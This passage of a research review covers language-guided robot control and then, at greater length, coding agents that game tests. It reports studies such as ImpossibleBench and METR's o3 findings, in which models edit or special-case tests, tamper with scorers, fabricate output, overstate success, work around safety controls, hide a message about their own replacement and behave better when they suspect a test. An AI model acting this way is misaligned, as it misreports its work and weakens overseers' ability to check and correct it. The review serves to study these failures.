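Suppose the model would move the arm 10 centimetres to the left without an instruction and 4 centimetres with one. With ω set to 1.5, the value used for π0.5, the arm moves 1 centimetre, since 10 + 1.5 × (4 − 10) = 1.

Either the same model or a second one trained on images alone can generate the movements without an instruction. On LIBERO-CF, the second model worked better. It raised how often π0.5 touched the named object from 30.8 to 46.3 percent and its success rate from 13.2 to 21.7 percent. The robot completed the scene's original task in 36.2 percent of trials, down from 60.9 percent. On a real robot, average success rose by 17.2 percentage points.

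The guidance thus restores some of the model's ability to follow the instruction, but most requests still fail. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot supply a skill the model lacks. A few extra demonstrations can help as much as the guidance. When a real robot had to put a cup in a basket, π0.5 succeeded in none of ten trials without demonstrations of that task and in eight of ten after two demonstrations. Adding guidance then brought no further improvement, though on some other tasks it still helped after two demonstrations.

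Zhang and colleagues retested the version that needs no second model. It again helped on LIBERO-CF, but it lowered success on the original LIBERO tasks from 96.7 to 87.7 percent. It also did not help π0.5 find moved objects overall, and with a can of soup the arm reached the target in 5 of 50 trials instead of 21. Amplifying the whole instruction can strengthen the influence of the remembered location as well as that of the request.

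The paper's own method strengthens the route through the image and suppresses the direct route. It raised success from 16.6 to 40.8 percent when objects had swapped places, and success on the original tasks fell only to 95.2 percent. It did not help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, which the model could not reliably locate by name.

### Using an instruction to interpret a demonstration

A language model can also help a robot learn without producing movements itself, so robot training does not overwrite what the model has already learned. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to work out which features of a demonstration matter. IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from examples of behaviour.

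In one task, a robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. If a demonstrator steers the mug round the laptop, the purpose may have been to avoid the laptop, stay near the person or follow a curve. A reward for any of these purposes would fit the demonstration, but the instruction "Stay away from the laptop" identifies the first as the intended one.

A 19-number description records the positions of the objects and the position and rotation of the gripper. GPT-4o receives the instruction and marks each number as relevant (m_j = 1) or irrelevant (m_j = 0). The reward model r then trains on the demonstrations with an added penalty:

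L_mask = Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) × | r(s^(j) | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ) |

Here s^(j) is the state s with random noise added to its j-th number. The penalty grows if noise in an irrelevant number changes the reward, so the model learns to ignore, for instance, the person's position when only the laptop matters. Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero is simpler but worked poorly with GPT-4o's marks, because one wrong mark could delete information the robot needed.

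When the demonstrator gives an unclear instruction, such as "Stay away", GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and suggests what the person wanted to avoid. Its suggestions included the right meaning in 76.4 percent of cases. The researchers used the most accurate of five rounds of suggestions to train the reward models, which makes this part of the method look better than it is.

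The claim of up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations comes from simulation, where the researchers measured how often each reward model scored the better of two paths higher. Masked IRL did well with as few as five demonstrations per preference, and a model that received the instruction without the masks needed on average 4.7 times as many to match it. That model also used a pretrained language encoder, so the figure measures the benefit of using a language model to identify what is relevant, not the benefit of having any language prior.

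The simulated people also had preferences built from five simple features, such as distance from the laptop. Clear instructions named the features that mattered, but real requests are seldom this simple or clear. In a test on a real robot arm, two experts guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. The researchers then used each learned reward to choose a path from a fixed set. The gap between the chosen paths and the best available was 44.8 percent smaller with GPT-4o's masks than for the model without masks, and 59.4 percent smaller with perfect masks.

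## Coding agents that exploit tests although they recognise the intended task

The purpose of a programming task is usually clear from the code. A function named "is_prime" should identify prime numbers, a comment above it may explain this, and its tests list the outputs the author expects for particular inputs. Language models train on a great deal of code like this, so they seldom have trouble identifying what the author wants. The robots that guessed their task from the scene had largely stopped using their instructions, whereas some coding agents can explain an instruction correctly and still pass the tests in a way its author did not want.

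Coding tasks are useful for studying whether an agent that recognises the intended task also pursues it, but the tests are themselves evidence of what the author wants. If they disagree with the written description, an agent that follows the tests may be gaming them, or it may honestly treat them as the better guide.

### Tests that contradict the specification

A program that passes its tests through a trick normally gets the same score as one that works. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by making the tests impossible to pass honestly. They took 103 short algorithm problems and 349 repairs to real software from existing benchmarks, and used a language model to alter the tests. In one version, a single test expects a wrong answer, such as "not prime" for 7. In the other, an extra test contradicts an existing one. For the software repairs, they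 discarded any altered tests that the known correct repair could pass.

The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on what had failed. An agent could not pass while following its instructions, which were to implement the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain the problem if a test was flawed.

On software repairs with one wrong test, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 54 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 48 percent and o3 39 percent. On repairs with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54 percent of the time, Opus 4.1 50 percent and o3 49 percent. Rates were much lower on the short problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9 percent of those with one wrong test.

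Zhong and colleagues count every pass as cheating, which is sometimes too harsh. In one of their examples, an altered test required two references to the same class to be different. Claude Sonnet 3.7 changed the test to require that they be the same and added a comment explaining why. This broke the instruction not to touch the tests, but the correction was right, and the model's program may have done what the specification asked. Editing tests accounted for more than 79 percent of the Claude models' passes with contradictory tests, so their cheating rates may include other such repairs.

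Other programs passed by returning the wrong answer only for the input in the faulty test and following the specification everywhere else. A model that had misread the specification would probably have applied the same wrong rule to every input, so the single exception suggests that the model had worked out the right rule, unless it took the test to describe a genuine special case. OpenAI's models mostly used this method when a single test was wrong.

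Lack of skill does not explain the results either, because the models passed the impossible version of a task more often when its original version was easier.

### Wording and a way out

The researchers tried four prompts on short problems whose tests contradicted the specification. The loosest prompt asked the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so a high pass rate under it is little evidence of whether a model adopts the intended task. But GPT-5 and o3 still passed more than 85 percent of the time when the prompt didn't demand that they pass the tests. The strictest prompt, also used in the main experiment, told the model to stop if it found a flawed test and not to shape the code around it. Under this prompt, GPT-5's pass rate fell to 1 percent, from as high as 92 percent with looser wording, while o3 still passed 33 percent of the time.

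GPT-5's difficulty on these short tasks, then, was mostly in deciding which source to trust and what to do about a conflict, and a few sentences of instruction resolved both. Instructions helped much less on the software repairs, where GPT-5 passed 66 percent of the contradictory tests with looser wording and 54 percent with strict wording.

Letting models end a task by flagging it for a person worked better. On the same repairs, the rate of exploiting tests fell from 54 to 9 percent for GPT-5 and from 49 to 12 percent for o3, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1. The ordinary harness had kept returning failed submissions, so the agent had no accepted way to finish honestly.

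Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found a similar effect in a data-entry task. The agent had to complete several written tasks, but one task's file was empty, and the checking program tested only the format of the answers. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the checking program and invented a summary of an article that did not exist. When the prompt told models to skip anything they could not solve, fabrication fell to 7 percent for Grok and below 3 percent for every other model. A similar option helped less in coding problems with an incorrect test.

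Designers can also remove the opportunity to exploit tests. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests brought the rate of exploitation close to zero, but agents then did worse on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of this decline in performance and stopped agents from editing the tests, but agents could still write code that treated the test cases as exceptions.

### Asking the model what the user wanted

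The simplest way to check whether a model recognises the intended task is to ask it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI agents can do, did this with o3. When asked to write a fast program for a calculation, o3 instead wrote code that retrieved the correct answer from the scoring system and interfered with the timing. METR then asked whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. The CoastRunners agent had no knowledge of races and could not have answered such a question.

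An answer given afterwards does not prove that o3 was considering the user's wishes while it worked. METR has some evidence of what o3 was thinking at the time, because OpenAI searched its private reasoning on 2,752 of METR's earlier queries and shared the most suspicious cases. The reasoning closely matched the plans o3 had described openly. o3 therefore planned the exploits, but this does not show that it weighed them against what the user wanted.

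METR also added sentences to the prompt of another task and ran each version 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results.

| Sentence added to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned to reward hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

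The difference between 80 and 95 percent is only three runs, so we can't conclude that appealing to the designer's intentions made things worse, but it clearly did not solve the problem. The strict prompt in ImpossibleBench may have worked better on short problems because it specified which source should take priority and what to do instead, whereas METR's sentences contained only general requests for good conduct. The tasks also differed, so this explanation is a guess.

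How often o3 exploited a task depended heavily on the task. METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of runs across one large set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common in a set of AI research tasks where the agent could see the whole scoring function, and o3 eventually did it in every run of one of those tasks. These figures are for an earlier version of o3, and METR may have missed some cases.

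People attempted the same tasks and earned more money for better scores, but METR knows of only one person who exploited a task in this way. This comparison makes people look slightly better than they were, because they had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did so.

### Honest misreadings

On some tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploit was what the user wanted. METR also describes a task that restricted which operations a program could use. Models often used forbidden operations, but they may have forgotten the restriction. A model may also interpret a test as a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge.

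Some cases in ImpossibleBench are also ambiguous. One task was to replace a program's outdated option names, but the altered test expected the program to prefer an old name when both the old and new names were present. Claude Opus 4.1 kept that preference and justified it as "backward compatibility", a respectable concern in programming. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. A second model, used to detect cheating, accepted the explanation.

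Stating the intention and running the task again is one way to tell whether an agent misread the goal or recognised it without adopting it. An agent that misread the goal should change its behaviour, while the other may carry on. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes Anthropic's account of a customer-service test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed by finding an indirect way to make a change that the policy did not allow directly. The behaviour disappeared when the policy included an explanation that it was meant to prevent every route to the change. This looks like a misreading, or at least like a willingness to follow the intention once it was stated.

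By the same standard, o3's behaviour in METR's tasks looks like a failure of adoption. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a similar case from METR's 2026 tests, in which an Anthropic agent used a workaround even though its instructions forbade cheating and workarounds.

Another approach compares two equally ambiguous situations. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tasks, a model sorts a user's email into messages to read and messages to ignore. In one version, a message suggests replacing the user's email assistant, which is the model itself. In the other, it suggests replacing the assistant in a different program. If the model were just unsure whether such suggestions matter, it should hide both equally often. The researchers therefore counted only how much more often it hid the message about itself.

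They argue that the instructions for their other tasks must be clear enough because at least one model rarely exploited most of these tasks. This is weaker evidence, since a model may avoid an exploit because it did not find it, or because it happened to interpret ambiguous instructions as the researchers intended.

A model that exploits a test may have made an honest mistake or decided to take a shortcut, and its own explanation can be consistent with either. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

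Whether an agent misread the task or knowingly exploited the tests matters for choosing a remedy, because clearer instructions can correct a misreading but may do nothing for an agent that already understands them. The distinction matters less to someone who only wants a valid score. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, points out that an unintended solution invalidates a measurement whatever the model intended.

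### Training for the score

Pretraining teaches a model what programmers usually want, but later reinforcement learning rewards it for passing checks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning. In every pair, the trained model exploited the eight test settings more often, with a relative increase of 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in coding settings and 43 percent in the others.

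Part of this increase may reflect greater skill, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit them. All six models tested at two levels of reasoning effort exploited the settings more often at the higher level, although in three cases the difference was within the margin of error.

Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested adoption more directly. The researchers trained o3 on statements about what users and developers wanted and what a grading program would reward, then examined its behaviour when the two conflicted. o3 strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training progressed. Since the researchers had given o3 both kinds of information, a failure to identify either is unlikely to explain the result.

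Companies do not release enough about their largest models for outsiders to follow the whole process, so Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained four small Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on simple grid worlds written as text. The prompt gave the grid and the available actions but no goal. The researchers trained the models on a visible reward and kept a hidden score of how well they did what the designer wanted.

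One of these worlds is a miniature boat race. The agent earns a visible reward for crossing arrows in the right direction, but the designer wants it to complete laps, which a hidden score measures. Before training, all four models did badly on both. After training, they stepped back and forth over a single arrow. The two larger models earned a visible reward of about 22, but their hidden score ended near 0, compared with about 50 for a model that completes laps.

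The exploit earned no more visible reward than completing laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger reasoning model with no training on the game, completed laps and earned a visible reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48. Because the two strategies earned nearly the same visible reward, the models' prior expectations could have determined which one they used. Those expectations led the small models to the nearest points, and once training had reinforced that habit, they never tried a full lap.

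In a second world, a short route crosses a square that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, although the designer wants the agent to avoid the square at all times. The 14-billion-parameter model reached a visible reward of about 40 but a hidden score of about 25, in a run that ended before training had settled.

Çağatan and Zhao tried several common remedies:

- Giving credit for individual steps, instead of whole episodes, did not change the outcome.
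- A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit but did not prevent it.
- Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two did not help.
- A small bonus for varied output had no effect on the exploits, and a larger one made the output incoherent.

These results show that language pretraining did not prevent the models from reward hacking. Whereas o3 apparently recognised the intended task, these models may not have. The prompt did not say that the designer wanted laps or disliked the penalised square, and the untrained models had shown little sign of inferring this.

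To test whether the missing goal was the cause, the researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still well below the 48 that the reasoning model reached without being told. They conclude that an unclear task is not the main cause. But stating the goal closed more than half of the gap between the two models, and the rest could be due to a difference in skill.

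Inoculation prompting is a remedy that changes the instructions instead of the reward. During training, developers tell the model that exploits are allowed, so a model that exploits a task is following its instructions, and training does not reward it for ignoring them. Rogero reports that this has worked better than some alternatives, but that researchers do not have a good understanding of why it works and have found gaps in it.

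### Rates in 2026

Newer models exploit some tests less often. *Reward Hacking* compares Claude Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6 on impossible tasks. It summarises the system card for Mythos Preview, which is Anthropic's published report on the model's abilities and risks.

| Impossible task | Instruction | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No added instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
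| Coding | Told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer | Told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The instruction made a large difference to Mythos Preview. With Opus 4.6, it helped in the coding tasks but coincided with more hacking in the computer tasks.

The trend is not uniform. According to Rogero, METR found that Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 percent of its attempts at some early versions of long coding tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released later, cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on its main set of software tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on a test.

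OpenAI then built an evaluation to test whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond the target it was allowed to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48 percent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model was less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. When Anthropic monitored internal use, it found the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions, always to finish the user's task. This figure cannot be compared with the rates on impossible tasks, because most ordinary requests give a model no reason to cheat.

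Rogero also cites a study by the research organisation Transluce, which searched real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened checks on their work. Nearly 2 percent of sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. The two rates may differ because the studies counted different behaviour and because one counted single completions while the other counted whole sessions.

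### Recognising that the environment is a test

A model that can infer the purpose of a program can also infer the purpose of an evaluation. OpenAI has published extracts from models' reasoning that show some of the cues they use. Given an impossible coding task, one model reasoned about whether hidden tests might run after submission and catch its workaround. Another took the wording of its instructions as a sign that nobody could check its answers, then raised the possibility of a "hidden evaluation". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls reasoning about how a task will be graded or rewarded "verbalized metagaming".

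In a web-search evaluation, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark its question came from and looked for the answer key. Rogero reports that Anthropic found two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models rarely mentioned being in a test, but the true rate could be higher because developers release only part of the models' reasoning. Transformer, a news site about AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being in a test much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that Apollo Research considered its own tests of Astra less informative as a result.

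Good behaviour is weaker evidence that a model has adopted the intended goal if the model suspects a test. In a hypothetical example, an agent that has adopted the goal always behaves well, while one that has not behaves well half the time when it sees no sign of a test and 95 percent of the time when it suspects one. Ten runs of good behaviour with no sign of a test multiply the odds that the agent has adopted the goal by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, whereas ten such runs when it suspects a test multiply them by (1 / 0.95)¹⁰, or about 1.7.

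Experiments suggest that the problem is real. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that when Anthropic adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it mention tests less, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI amended it to add that observing no failures does not establish reliability. Astra's zero percent is therefore good evidence that it behaves well in similar evaluations, but weaker evidence of how it behaves when nothing suggests that anybody is checking.

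A misunderstanding can also look like good behaviour. In another grid world, Çağatan and Zhao gave agents a high hidden score for not avoiding a square that might shut them down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it mistook the square for an object to collect and walked straight into it.

Monitoring ordinary use avoids some of these problems, because real work contains fewer signs of a test. But in ImpossibleBench, monitors caught only 42 to 65 percent of the exploits in real software, and the ones they missed came with plausible explanations such as backward compatibility.
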